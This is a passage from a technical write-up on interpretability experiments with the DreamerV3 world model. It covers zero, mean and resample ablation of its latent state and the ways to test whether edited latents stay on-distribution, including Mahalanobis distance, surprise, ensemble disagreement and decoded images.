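Here $n_t$ is a candidate for the new memory, $u_t$ is a gate that sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $\odot$ means unit-by-unit multiplication. A sigmoid keeps the gate between 0 and 1, and a tanh keeps the candidate between −1 and 1. Each new value is a weighted average of the candidate and the old value, so a value that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range.

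DreamerV3 modifies this design, for example by splitting the recurrent weights into eight blocks, but the argument depends only on the tanh and the weighted average, which keep each unit between −1 and 1. Zero, the mean and any donor's value all fall within this range, but a given unit may use only part of it. The gem unit in the maze was 0.2 or 0.8, so zero is outside that unit's range even though a gated recurrent unit can produce it.

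The other weights in the network have adapted to each unit's usual values. Suppose a unit's value $h$ is normally close to 0.7, and another unit's candidate is $\tanh(2h - 1.4)$, which is then close to 0. Replacing $h$ with zero changes the candidate to $\tanh(-1.4) \approx -0.89$, near the bottom of its range. Replacing $h$ with its mean keeps the candidate close to 0. The mean is therefore less disruptive when a unit stays close to one typical value.

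#### Zeroing the whole recurrent state

Zeroing all of $h$ might be more natural than zeroing part of it, because it could resemble the start of an episode. At the first step, $f$ needs a previous latent, but none exists and the equations don't specify a substitute. The PyTorch version of DreamerV3 resets the code and the memory at episode boundaries. In implementations from the DreamerV2 generation, the initial code and logits are zeros, and the recurrent state takes the default start of its gated unit, normally also zeros. Another implementation could learn the starting vector along with the other weights. The PyTorch version also comes with a warning that the official DreamerV3 source code continues to change and that its settings can differ from the published ones, so a researcher would need to check the version that trained the agent. If that version learned its starting vector, zero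 has no special meaning, and the learned vector is the natural baseline for erased memory.

Even in a version that starts from zeros, the match is only partial. The model feeds the zeros into $f$, which produces $h_1$, and the actor receives $h_1$. Because $f$ has biases, $h_1$ can be far from zero. So $f$ receives a zero recurrent state in normal operation, at least when the previous code is also zero, but the actor, the posterior and the decoder do not.

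A closer imitation of an episode start takes three steps:

1. Replace the previous recurrent state, code and action with their starting values.
2. Run $f$ once to get $h_1$.
3. Draw the code from the posterior, using $h_1$ and the current observation.

The actor now receives the recurrent state that begins every episode, together with an observation from the middle of one. This may hardly matter in a maze where episodes begin at random locations, but in Minecraft it is unusual for an agent in its initial state to be holding an iron pickaxe. Training probably doesn't prepare DreamerV3 for this combination, since replayed sequences that begin mid-episode start from stored latents. Hafner and colleagues list this storage among the changes from earlier Dreamer versions. A model without stored latents has to begin such sequences from some default state, so its training may prepare it much better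 for a mid-episode reset.

Zeroing only a few units leaves the model in a state that no episode begins with, so it isn't a milder version of the same reset. DreamerV3's default model, with 200 million parameters, has 8,192 recurrent units. If a researcher zeroes 100 of them, the other 8,092 still contain the history of the episode.

#### Averages over different situations

Mean ablation works well for a unit with one typical value, but many parts of a memory should have several. Suppose two units store the direction in which the agent faces:

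| Direction | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0.9 |
| East | 0.9 | 0 |
| South | 0 | −0.9 |
| West | −0.9 | 0 |

If the reference runs cover all four directions equally, the mean is (0, 0), which encodes no direction. Mean and zero ablation are then the same edit, and it produces a state the agent has never been in. If the runs cover only north and east, the mean is (0.45, 0.45). This might act as a weak signal for north-east, a direction the agent never faces, in which case mean ablation would insert a new direction instead of removing the original.

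Averaging only over similar situations reduces this problem. An average over whole episodes mixes the start of the maze, the corridor and the fork, while an average over runs at the fork at least describes a fork. But a narrower dataset also preserves more of the original information. If all the runs face north, the mean is (0, 0.9), and the ablation removes nothing from a recipient that also faces north. Resampling from runs in all four directions avoids this trade-off, because every value it writes is a real direction and the draws together contain no information about the recipient's direction.

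### Swapping the whole latent or only part of it

Copying both $h$ and $z$ from a donor inserts a latent that occurred in a real run. The actor has no other input, so the recipient takes on the donor's action probabilities. If the donor turned left with probability 95%, the recipient now does too. This doesn't show which part of the latent holds the information, but it is a useful check that the intervention code works, and it gives a full-size effect to compare with partial swaps.

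The inserted latent also stays normal for only one step if the agent acts in a real environment. The next observation comes from the recipient's surroundings, so the posterior combines it with the donor's memory. A rollout has no observations, so the model continues as it would have from the donor's latent.

To locate information, a researcher has to swap only part of the latent, which creates a hybrid state. Yao and colleagues' reference experiment is a mild example. They had DreamerV3 process 64 real frames and then predict four steps without observations. At the next step, they replaced the logits of its prior with reference values computed from that step's real observation, but kept the recurrent state from the model's own predictions. They did the same with STORM, keeping the transformer's history instead of a recurrent state.

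The predicted image improved immediately in all three tasks. For DreamerV3, the gain was 2.7 percentage points in Crafter, a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft, 0.5 in balancing a pole on a cart, and 1.1 in the platform game CoinRun. The scores measure different things in each task, so the gains aren't comparable, but they show that a hybrid can still produce sensible predictions. However, donor and recipient had shared the same history until a few steps earlier and followed the same actions, so the code and the memory conflicted little. A code from another episode would be a much harder test. Yao and colleagues also found that the recurrent memory carried the effect forward in DreamerV3.

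Hybrids become a problem when the parts depend on each other. Suppose two binary variables in the code always agree, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. If a researcher resamples each from its own random donor, the new values disagree with probability

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each value is perfectly ordinary, but half of the pairs are impossible. With five such pairs, the chance of at least one impossible pair is

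$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

Replacing only one variable in each pair with a random donor's value gives the same numbers. Replacing all ten variables with values from a single donor gives no impossible pairs, because the donor's values are consistent with each other.

In DreamerV3, the "impossible" combinations are rare rather than impossible, because the 1% uniform mixture would make two such variables disagree in about 1% of latents, and at least one of five pairs disagree in about 5%. Training would therefore include some of these combinations, but independent resampling would raise the share of latents with at least one disagreeing pair from 5% to 97%. A real code has more variables, and nobody knows in advance which of them depend on each other. Taking all the variables from one donor is the safer default unless the purpose is to separate them.

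The same goes for units of $h$. DreamerV3 divides them into eight blocks, each with 1,024 units in the default model, and the recurrent weights connect units only within a block. Swapping in a whole block from one donor keeps these closely connected units together. However, the model also feeds a linear embedding of the recurrent state into $f$ so that the blocks can exchange information, so the rest of the memory may still conflict with the new block. The network also may not store one kind of information per block.

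### Three meanings of "on-distribution"

A claim that an edited latent is on-distribution can mean at least three different things, even after the researcher has named the reference distribution:

- **Each part alone:** $h$ and $z$ are both values that occur in the reference distribution, ignoring how they combine.
- **The code given the memory:** $z$ is a plausible code for this particular $h$.
- **The parts jointly:** the pair $(h, z)$ is a plausible latent as a whole.

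The last two are easy to confuse. Probability theory separates them:

$$p(h, z) = p(h)\, p(z \mid h)$$

A latent is jointly plausible if $h$ is plausible and $z$ is plausible given $h$. If a researcher writes an implausible $h$ and then draws $z$ from the prior, $z$ fits $h$ as well as the prior allows, but the latent is still jointly implausible because $h$ is. Conversely, if $h$ and $z$ are each plausible on their own but come from different runs, $z$ can be implausible given $h$, which makes the latent jointly implausible.

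The table shows these tests applied to the actor's input during play. "Redrawn" means the model draws the code again from the posterior after the edit, using the recipient's current observation.

| Edit | Each part normal alone? | Code fits memory? | Pair plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code zeroed or averaged | No | No | No |
| Logits zeroed | Valid code, wrong frequencies | Rarely | Rarely |
| Code from a random donor | Yes | Only if the situations are similar | Only if the situations are similar |
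| All of $h$ zeroed, code redrawn | Not $h$ | Uncertain, since this $h$ is new to the posterior | No |
| All of $h$ from a donor, code redrawn | Usually | Only if the observation suits the donor's memory | Only if the observation suits the donor's memory |
| $h$ and $z$ from the same donor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table lists only what to expect from the way each edit works. Measuring plausibility in a trained model is a separate problem.

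When Benfeghoul and colleagues recompute the code after adjusting DreamerV3's recurrent state, they choose the most likely code instead of sampling one. They also penalise changes that move the posterior more than 1 nat from where it started, so that the latent still represents the current observation. In an ablation, such a penalty could prevent the change that the researcher wants to study. By editing $h$ and then recomputing the code, a researcher can test what the agent would do if it had a different memory and saw the same thing.

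There is no equally simple way to fit $h$ to a given code, because DreamerV3 has no network that predicts the memory from the code. A researcher can instead look for donors with the same or a similar code. At the fork in the maze, these would be runs where the agent has the same view but passed the gem on the other side. Donor and recipient then differ mainly in memory, which is what the experiment studies.

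### Drawing the code from the model's own prior

DreamerV3 already contains a source of replacement codes that depend on the memory. At the chosen step, the researcher keeps $h_t$, discards the code from the posterior and draws a new one from the prior:

$$\tilde{z}_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

The new code contains only what the model could predict from its memory. This is a conditional form of resample ablation, because the new code is one the model might have had with this particular past, whereas ordinary resampling uses a code it might have had in any of the reference runs.

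The method follows from the architecture rather than from established practice in ablation studies, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used a closely related one in *Biased Dreams*, which examined how well Dreamer-type models detect when their predictions are unreliable. For comparison with ordinary rollouts, they generated sequences in which each code was a one-step draw from the prior, starting from a latent that the posterior had just updated. They did this on four simulated control tasks, from 1,000 random starting states per trained model and for 50 steps each. They treated these sequences as the best-informed rollouts the model could produce, not as an ablation, but the operation at each step is the same.

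A variation on the maze shows what the edit removes. Suppose the gem is now visible at the fork and the actor reads the gem's side from $z$. As before, the agent turns right with probability 95% if the code indicates right, and 5% if it indicates left. In the run we are studying, the gem is on the right.

| What the memory predicts | Chance of "right" in the new code | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|
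| Only that gems are on the right in three quarters of runs | 75% | 72.5% |
| Probably right, after an earlier glimpse | 90% | 86% |
| Certainly right | 100% | 95% |

In the first row, the result is the same as with random donors. In the last row, the ablation has no effect, although the actor still relies entirely on $z$, because $h$ had already predicted the gem's side and the new code therefore still contains it. Drawing from the prior can't remove anything that $h$ predicts, so it isn't a total ablation in Li and Janson's sense. A large effect shows that the agent used something new in the observation, but a small effect may only mean that the observation was predictable.

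Observations are often predictable. An agent that watches a ball roll across the screen can usually predict its next position, so a latent drawn from the prior encodes almost the same position as the original. In the original maze, where the gem is out of sight at the fork, this ablation can't reveal that the agent relies on its memory of the gem, so the researcher has to edit $h$ to find that out.

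The actor was trained on such codes in imagined rollouts, but $f$ and the decoder were not, so we can be less sure that they handle these codes well. Hafner and colleagues use a factorised prior, which draws each variable independently given $h$. Suppose again that two variables always agree, and that their value can't be predicted from the memory. The prior can only give each value a probability of one half, so the two variables disagree in half of the draws. With five such pairs, 97% of draws again contain at least one impossible pair.

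Training discourages such duplicates. If the posterior is certain of both values, the divergence between posterior and prior is $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ nats for the pair, compared with 0.69 for a single variable that carries the same information. The loss that makes codes more predictable therefore favours storing the information once. But this loss is weak and has a cut-off, so some dependence between variables can remain. A researcher who finds strong dependence can instead copy the whole code from a run with a similar $h$, if one exists, which keeps the variables consistent with one another.

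How often the researcher draws from the prior also changes the question:

- **At one step:** the agent misses a single observation, as if it had blinked. The next observation can restore what it missed if the information is still visible.
- **At every step, for both actor and memory:** no observation enters the latent any more. The agent acts blindfolded, with only its starting memory and its own actions to go on.
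- **At every step, for the actor only:** the memory still receives the posterior code. Each observation then reaches the actor one step late, through $h$. This corresponds to the sequences of Berger and colleagues.

In a slow task, the delayed version may hardly affect the agent, while the blindfolded version makes it walk into walls. Both versions write values from the same prior into the latent, so a report naming only the baseline would omit what caused the difference.

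## How can one tell whether an edited latent is still on-distribution?

The usual way to check whether an edited latent is on-distribution is to score how unusual it is and see whether that score falls within the normal range for unedited latents from held-out episodes. The unedited latents should be the kind that the network under study was trained on, which are posterior latents from replayed experience for the dynamics network $f$ and latents from imagined rollouts for the actor.

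An edit can make one part of the latent unusual by itself, make the code inconsistent with the memory, or make the whole latent implausible. No single score detects all three problems. Several common scores also rate an average as normal, so they are unreliable for checking mean ablation.

### Distance from the average

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a latent $s$ is from the average of the reference latents, relative to how much they vary:

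$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. For a single unit, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several units, $D$ is also large when their values are an unusual combination. If two units have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the pair (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, while the pair (1, −1) has a distance of 14.1, even though each value is ordinary for its unit. This makes the score promising for hybrid states. Challagundla and colleagues include it in WorldModelLens, where they fit one Gaussian to the latents.

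But a single Gaussian describes a memory badly if the memory has several typical values. Suppose a unit is close to +0.8 in half the runs and close to −0.8 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The mean is 0, and the overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.81$. Mean and zero ablation both write 0 here, which has a distance of 0, the best possible score. A real value of 0.8 has a distance of about 1. The ablated value therefore scores as more typical than the real ones, though it lies eight within-cluster standard deviations from the center of either cluster.

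*Rainproof* (2022) describes this problem in networks that generate text, whose internal features form several clusters. In classification, researchers can avoid it by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that if the normal data are a mixture of Gaussians with the same covariance, the distance to the nearest cluster is the best possible score for separating them from outliers spread evenly over the space. This is only approximately true, and the approximation is best when the clusters are equally common and hardly overlap. In the example, the ablated value is at a distance of 8 from the nearest cluster, while most real values are at less than 2.

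World-model latents don't come with class labels, so the researcher has to find the clusters first. There may be too many to find, since a memory that stores ten independent yes-or-no facts could have 1,024 clusters.

The clusters may not be Gaussian either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the lengths of a classifier's feature vectors vary strongly both across and within classes. The fitted Gaussians don't reproduce this variation, which makes the distance worse at detecting outliers. To correct this, the paper first rescales the features to a common length. This could make ablated latents harder to detect, because zeroing part of a latent shortens the vector and rescaling would hide some of that change.

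### Why an average passes in many dimensions

Mean ablation can pass the test even if the reference latents form a single Gaussian. With $k$ dimensions, $D^2$ is the sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables, so it averages $k$, and a typical latent lies about $\sqrt{k}$ from the mean. The standard deviation of $D$ is about 0.7, however large $k$ is.

The recurrent state in the continuous-code models of Berger and colleagues has 200 dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, a typical point is about 14 from the mean, and nearly all points are between 12 and 16 from it. Practically no points fall near the mean.

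The same effect occurs with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 200 flips is 200 heads, but a typical sequence has only about 120. Likewise, the average latent is the most probable single point but is very unlike a typical latent.

A test that flags only large distances will therefore always pass a latent in which every unit has its average value. A two-sided test, which also flags distances that are too small, would catch it. It would also catch mean ablation of half the units, which reduces the distance to about 10 if the units vary independently. It would miss mean ablation of only ten units, which reduces the distance from 14.1 to 13.8, well within the normal range.

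*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The library fits a Gaussian to each component's normal activations and flags an overwritten activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. That threshold makes sense in one dimension, but the two models Nadaf tested have 4,096 dimensions.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Normal points with a distance above 2 |
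|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 200 | 14.1 | Practically all |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically all |

As the formula stands, the library would flag almost every normal activation and accept mean-ablated ones. The actual distances also depend on how the software stabilises the covariance matrix, which it can't estimate fully from fewer than about 4,096 activations. Setting both an upper and a lower threshold from the distances of held-out activations would be safer.

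Nadaf then classifies a flagged activation as harmless if the patch changes the reward by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and as pernicious otherwise. If the test flags nearly everything, the label depends only on the size of the effect. Correctly ablating an important component would then count as pernicious because the component is important.

#### Small edits in large latents

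A distance computed over the whole latent can also miss a drastic change to one unit. With 200 dimensions, $D^2$ has a standard deviation of 20 across normal latents. If a researcher moves one independent unit from its mean to five standard deviations away, $D^2$ rises by 25, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) shows a similar failure in a simulation where only one of many dimensions carries the relevant difference. It fixes this by subtracting the distance under a second Gaussian, fitted to all the data without class labels, so that the uninformative dimensions cancel out. Natural errors in world models can also be concentrated. *MEND* (2026) found that a small share of tokens in a predicted latent accounted for a disproportionate share of the total error.

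In an ablation, the researcher already knows which part changed. Call the edited part $a$ and the rest of the latent $b$. For a Gaussian, the squared distance splits into two terms:

$$D^2(a, b) = D^2(b) + D^2(a \mid b)$$

The second term measures how far $a$ is from the value one would predict from $b$. Since the edit doesn't change $b$, only this term matters. For a single unit it is normally around 1, so a value of 25 stands out. It also shows whether a donor's value fits the recipient's other units. However, it still assumes a single Gaussian, so it would miss the two-cluster problem.

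### Distance to stored latents

Another option is to store many real latents and measure the distance from the edited latent to its nearest or $k$-th nearest neighbour among them. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, as *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) notes. In the two-cluster example, with 1,000 stored values per cluster, the stored value nearest to the ablated value of 0 is about 0.5 away. Most real values have a neighbour within 0.001, so the test easily flags the edit.

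The method is less reliable when latents have many dimensions. Two independent points from a standard 200-dimensional Gaussian are typically $\sqrt{400} = 20$ apart, but the mean is only about 14 from each of them. With 10,000 stored latents, the nearest one is about 17 from a normal latent and about 12 from the mean, so a test that flags only large distances again accepts the mean. The effect is probably weaker in a trained model because its units don't all vary independently, but the test should still flag distances that are too small.

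The set of stored latents also needs some care:

- **Remove the recipient's episode.** If the gem unit in the maze changes from 0.8 to 0.2, the edited latent is only 0.6 from the recipient's own unedited latent, whether or not the combination is plausible.
- **Remove the donor's episode.** A latent copied whole from a stored run has a distance of exactly 0.
- **Measure the code and the memory separately.** Changing the class of one categorical variable moves the one-hot code by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, more than twice as far as the gem edit moves the memory. In a combined distance, differences between codes can therefore drown out differences between memories.

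For DreamerV3's codes, one should check the format before measuring any distance. An averaged code has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 from the mean code, but it isn't one-hot, so checking that each variable has a single 1 catches it.

### Surprise at the next observation

DreamerV3 already computes a score that could serve as a test. Surprise is the divergence between the posterior, which uses the current observation, and the prior, which uses only the memory:

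$$\mathrm{surprise}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measured surprise in a driving simulator and a set of robot-safety tasks, using 15,000 steps per noise level. Surprise rose as they added noise to the observations. To handle broken sensors, they then had the agent rely on whichever subset of sensors gave the lowest surprise.

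This works if the memory is sound and the sensors may be faulty. After an ablation, the observation is real and the researcher has changed the memory. A high surprise value indicates that the two disagree, but not which one is wrong.

A successful edit should also cause surprise. Suppose a researcher changes the maze agent's memory from "gem on the right" to "gem on the left", and the agent later turns around and sees the gem on the right. The edited latent may look exactly like latents from runs with the gem on the left, but it contradicts the scene. Suppose a variable with 32 classes records the gem's side. There are two ways the edit could go:

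| Effect of the edit | Prior for the class that the agent then observes | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent but false memory | About 0.03%, from the 1% uniform mixture | About 8 nats |
| A ruined memory that predicts nothing | About 3%, as for every other class | About 3.4 nats |

Judged by surprise alone, the clean edit looks more than twice as bad as the destructive one.

Low surprise doesn't prove that the latent is normal. The edit may have damaged units that don't affect the prior. The posterior may also have stopped depending on the observation during training, a failure called posterior collapse, in which case the prior and posterior would match whatever the agent saw. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) proposes a detection bound to deal with this, partly by using predictions from an empty memory. But an empty memory in the middle of an episode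 can itself be an unusual input.

Surprise is more useful when the edit shouldn't change what the agent expects to see. In the maze's corridor, the view is the same whichever side the gem was on. An edit that changes only the gem's side should therefore leave surprise unchanged there, and an increase suggests that the edit disturbed something else. Where the views differ, the researcher can compare the edit with replacing the whole latent with one from a donor in a similar situation. The donor's latent is natural but contradicts the scene just as much. If the edit causes clearly more surprise than the full replacement, the contradiction alone can't explain the extra surprise.

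A rollout has no observations to compare predictions with, so any check has to rely on the model itself. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which studies systems that keep robots away from dangerous states, warns that such a check may only show that a wrong model is self-consistent.

### Disagreement between dynamics models

A researcher can also train several networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. Their predictions should agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. The comparison should use whole predicted distributions rather than single predicted outcomes, because if a door opens at random half the time, two well-trained networks may produce different outcomes even though both correctly predict 50%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does this for world models, using the Jensen–Rényi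 divergence between the predicted distributions to separate a lack of knowledge from randomness.

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement still tracks the true error as a rollout continues. Their four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. They tested one model with continuous codes and one with categorical codes like DreamerV3's, but without DreamerV3's other changes. They trained each model five times per task, alongside an ensemble of five next-latent predictors.

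For each training run, they chose the ten latents with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest from the trained agents' rollouts, then ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each. Many of the unusual latents came from rollouts that replayed recorded actions while the model's random draws led it somewhere else, so the actions no longer suited the situation.

To measure the true error, they trained an extra decoder to read the body's position from the latent. They then ran the same actions in the real simulator and compared the positions. The extra decoder hardly affected the agents' performance.

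| Starting latent | Disagreement during the rollout | True error during the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Low and stable | Grows |
| Unusual | Starts high, quickly falls to normal | Grows |

When the model received observations, its predictions stayed accurate from ordinary starts, and its errors from unusual starts shrank. Without observations, disagreement wrongly suggested that the rollouts had recovered.

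Berger and colleagues' explanation is that rollouts drift towards well-learned regions of latent space, even when the real environment would evolve differently. For the best training run on each task, they projected the latents onto two dimensions and plotted the average direction of movement. Rollouts from unusual latents joined the main flow. A model that predicted body positions directly, without a learned latent, became unstable when started from an unusual state. They call this qualitative evidence "observations rather than definitive findings" and do not yet have a formal account of the mechanism.

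Part of the fall in disagreement may also come from the choice of starting points. Latents picked for having the most extreme disagreement should show less extreme values afterwards, even without any pull towards familiar regions. But this can't explain why disagreement stayed low while the true error grew. The selection would also have missed any abnormal latent on which all five predictors agreed.

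These unusual latents came from the model's own rollouts rather than from ablations, so a zeroed memory might behave differently. Still, the result shows that normal-looking latents at later steps don't establish that the edited latent was on-distribution. An ablated latent could disturb the actor at the edited step and then drift back to a familiar but wrong state, after which every test on the latent would give a normal result. The researcher therefore has to test the latent at the edited step itself.

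The drift can also affect the measured outcome. In these tasks, rollouts systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. An ablation study that measures damage by imagined reward could therefore underestimate the damage.

### Looking at the decoded image

The most intuitive test is to decode the edited latent and look at the image. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) supports a version of this test for DreamerV3. It argues that the model's reconstructions quickly get worse on unfamiliar input, so reconstruction error can serve as a distance from the training data. But computing that error requires a true image, and an edited latent usually has none unless the researcher can build the intended scene in the simulator.

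Without a true image for comparison, the researcher can only judge whether the decoded image looks plausible, which is weak evidence. Hansen and Wang studied plausible but incorrect images in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 tasks. It encodes each image separately and predicts the codes with a transformer, so unlike DreamerV3 it has no recurrent state. Its encoder and decoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one. Given a new maze, for example, the model may draw the agent and goal in the correct places but surround them with the walls of a maze from training, which produces a plausible image of the wrong maze.

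They developed three scores for detecting failures without labels. One decodes a predicted latent $\hat z$, encodes the resulting image again and measures the change:

$$u_r = \big\|\hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\big\|$$

Another measures how much the prediction keeps changing while the model refines it from noise, and the third measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different noise. All three rise when there is more motion on screen, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion in the latents. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, the scores' rank correlations with how bad the rollouts were came to about 0.8 in absolute value.

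They also tested how well each score separates failures from successes, task by task. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Score | Model ignores the action | Rollout no better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and encode again | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during refinement | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Difference between noise seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
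| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |

All three scores beat nearest-neighbour distance. But in the last column, the amount of motion alone did about as well as the three scores, and slightly better than decoding and re-encoding. Much of their success there may be because they track which tasks are hard to predict rather than which latents are abnormal. The failures also arose naturally, so these results don't measure how well the scores would detect ablations.

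A researcher could try the decode-and-encode score on DreamerV3 by decoding the edited latent, giving the posterior the resulting image and the same memory, and checking whether the edited code comes back. This might reveal a code that clashes with the memory, but it can't reveal a fault in anything the image doesn't show. In the maze's corridor, the gem is out of sight, so the decoder may draw the same walls whether the gem unit is 0.8, 0.2 or 0. The actor could still react to the difference at the fork.

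A bad decoded image doesn't prove that the agent's choice is an artefact of the edit. The actor's input is the latent, not the decoded image, so an edit could disrupt the decoder without affecting the actor.

### When an unusual latent matters

An edited latent can be off-distribution without undermining the experiment. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce unusual internal states and when this is a problem.

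One study tested three editing methods on language models. The first adds the average difference in activations between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activations that lines up a chosen variable with certain coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between inputs. The study compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations.

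They also prove that swapping coordinates almost inevitably creates unusual states. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. If the donor is at $(r, 0)$ and the recipient at $(0, r)$, copying the donor's first coordinate gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Swaps are guaranteed to produce normal states only if every combination of the individual coordinates' normal values is itself normal. A convex set, one without dents or gaps, meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes. Partial resampling of a recurrent state therefore can't avoid abnormal hybrid states unless the donors are chosen carefully or the units can vary independently.

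#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result, since $W(h+v) = Wh$. The same can happen in nonlinear networks. The maze agent's actor depends only on whether the gem unit is above 0.5, so an unusual value of 0.65 has the same effect as the normal 0.8.

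A divergence is pernicious if it produces the behaviour through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the hidden units is above zero. Each class has two natural states, and the researcher tries to turn a class B state into a class A state by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

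| State | Inputs | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Edited B, first case | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Edited B, second case | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
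| Average of the two A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Both edits succeed, but the first one works only through $u_3$, which is never active for a natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the experiment had revealed how the network recognises class A. The last row follows from the same weights and shows a danger of mean ablation, because the average of two class A states isn't in class A.

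An edit can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra signal that favours it. The first edited state switches from class A to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas no natural state switches at a signal below 1. In a world model, the next observation could act like this extra signal. An edit might seem harmless in the corridor but change the agent's turn at the fork, for a reason unrelated to the information the researcher meant to remove.

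Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. If two changes inside a network cancel out, they don't affect a claim about its final output, but they can invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical check for whether an edited state's divergence from natural states is harmless, when "harmless" means "has no effect on the output". The researcher finds the natural states nearest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and adds the part of the edited state that lies off this surface to many other natural states. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the divergence counts as harmless. For DreamerV3, the output could be the actor's action probabilities. Unlike a cut-off on effect size, this check separates the effect of the abnormal part of the edit from the edit's total effect. But it is only approximate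 and can miss an effect that appears only in a context the researcher didn't test.

#### Keeping edited states close to natural ones

Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. For each edit, they average natural states that already have the values the edit is meant to produce. During training, an extra loss term pulls the edited state towards that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate.

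In a simulated task with ten classes, they trained the swap with a version of this loss alone. The earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 when they trained on behaviour alone, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The new loss also improved accuracy when they applied the learned directions to classes outside the training set. Over 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

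Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the modified loss has worked only in simple settings, and that a hidden mechanism may still be active even when divergence is reduced. The loss's target is also an average, so it can fail in the same way as the average of the two class A states in their small network.

This loss doesn't apply directly to zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation, because they have no learned directions to adjust. But using a donor that already has the intended combination of properties, such as a maze run with the same view but the gem on the other side, serves the same purpose. The edit is less precise, because copying the whole latent also copies anything else that differs between the two runs.

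## Does an edited latent keep its intended meaning as the model runs on?

A latent can be typical of training and still describe the wrong situation. For example, if a researcher copies a whole latent from a different maze into the maze agent, it passes any typicality test because it occurred in a real run, even though it describes the wrong maze.

You can check what an edit did by letting the model run on and looking at its predictions. If the edit changes the gem's stored location from the right to the left, a rollout in which the agent turns back should show the gem on the left. Everything unrelated to the gem, such as the walls and the agent's position, should look as it would have without the edit.

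Edits that remove information need a different check. Suppose the researcher resamples the gem's side from random donors, and the gem is on the right in three quarters of the reference runs. Rollouts should then show it on the right about 75% of the time, whichever side it was on in the recipient. With zero or mean ablation, the researcher has no donor run to use as a reference for the scene the model should predict, but can still check that the rollouts no longer depend on the recipient's gem and that the rest of the scene is intact.

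### Comparing runs that share their noise

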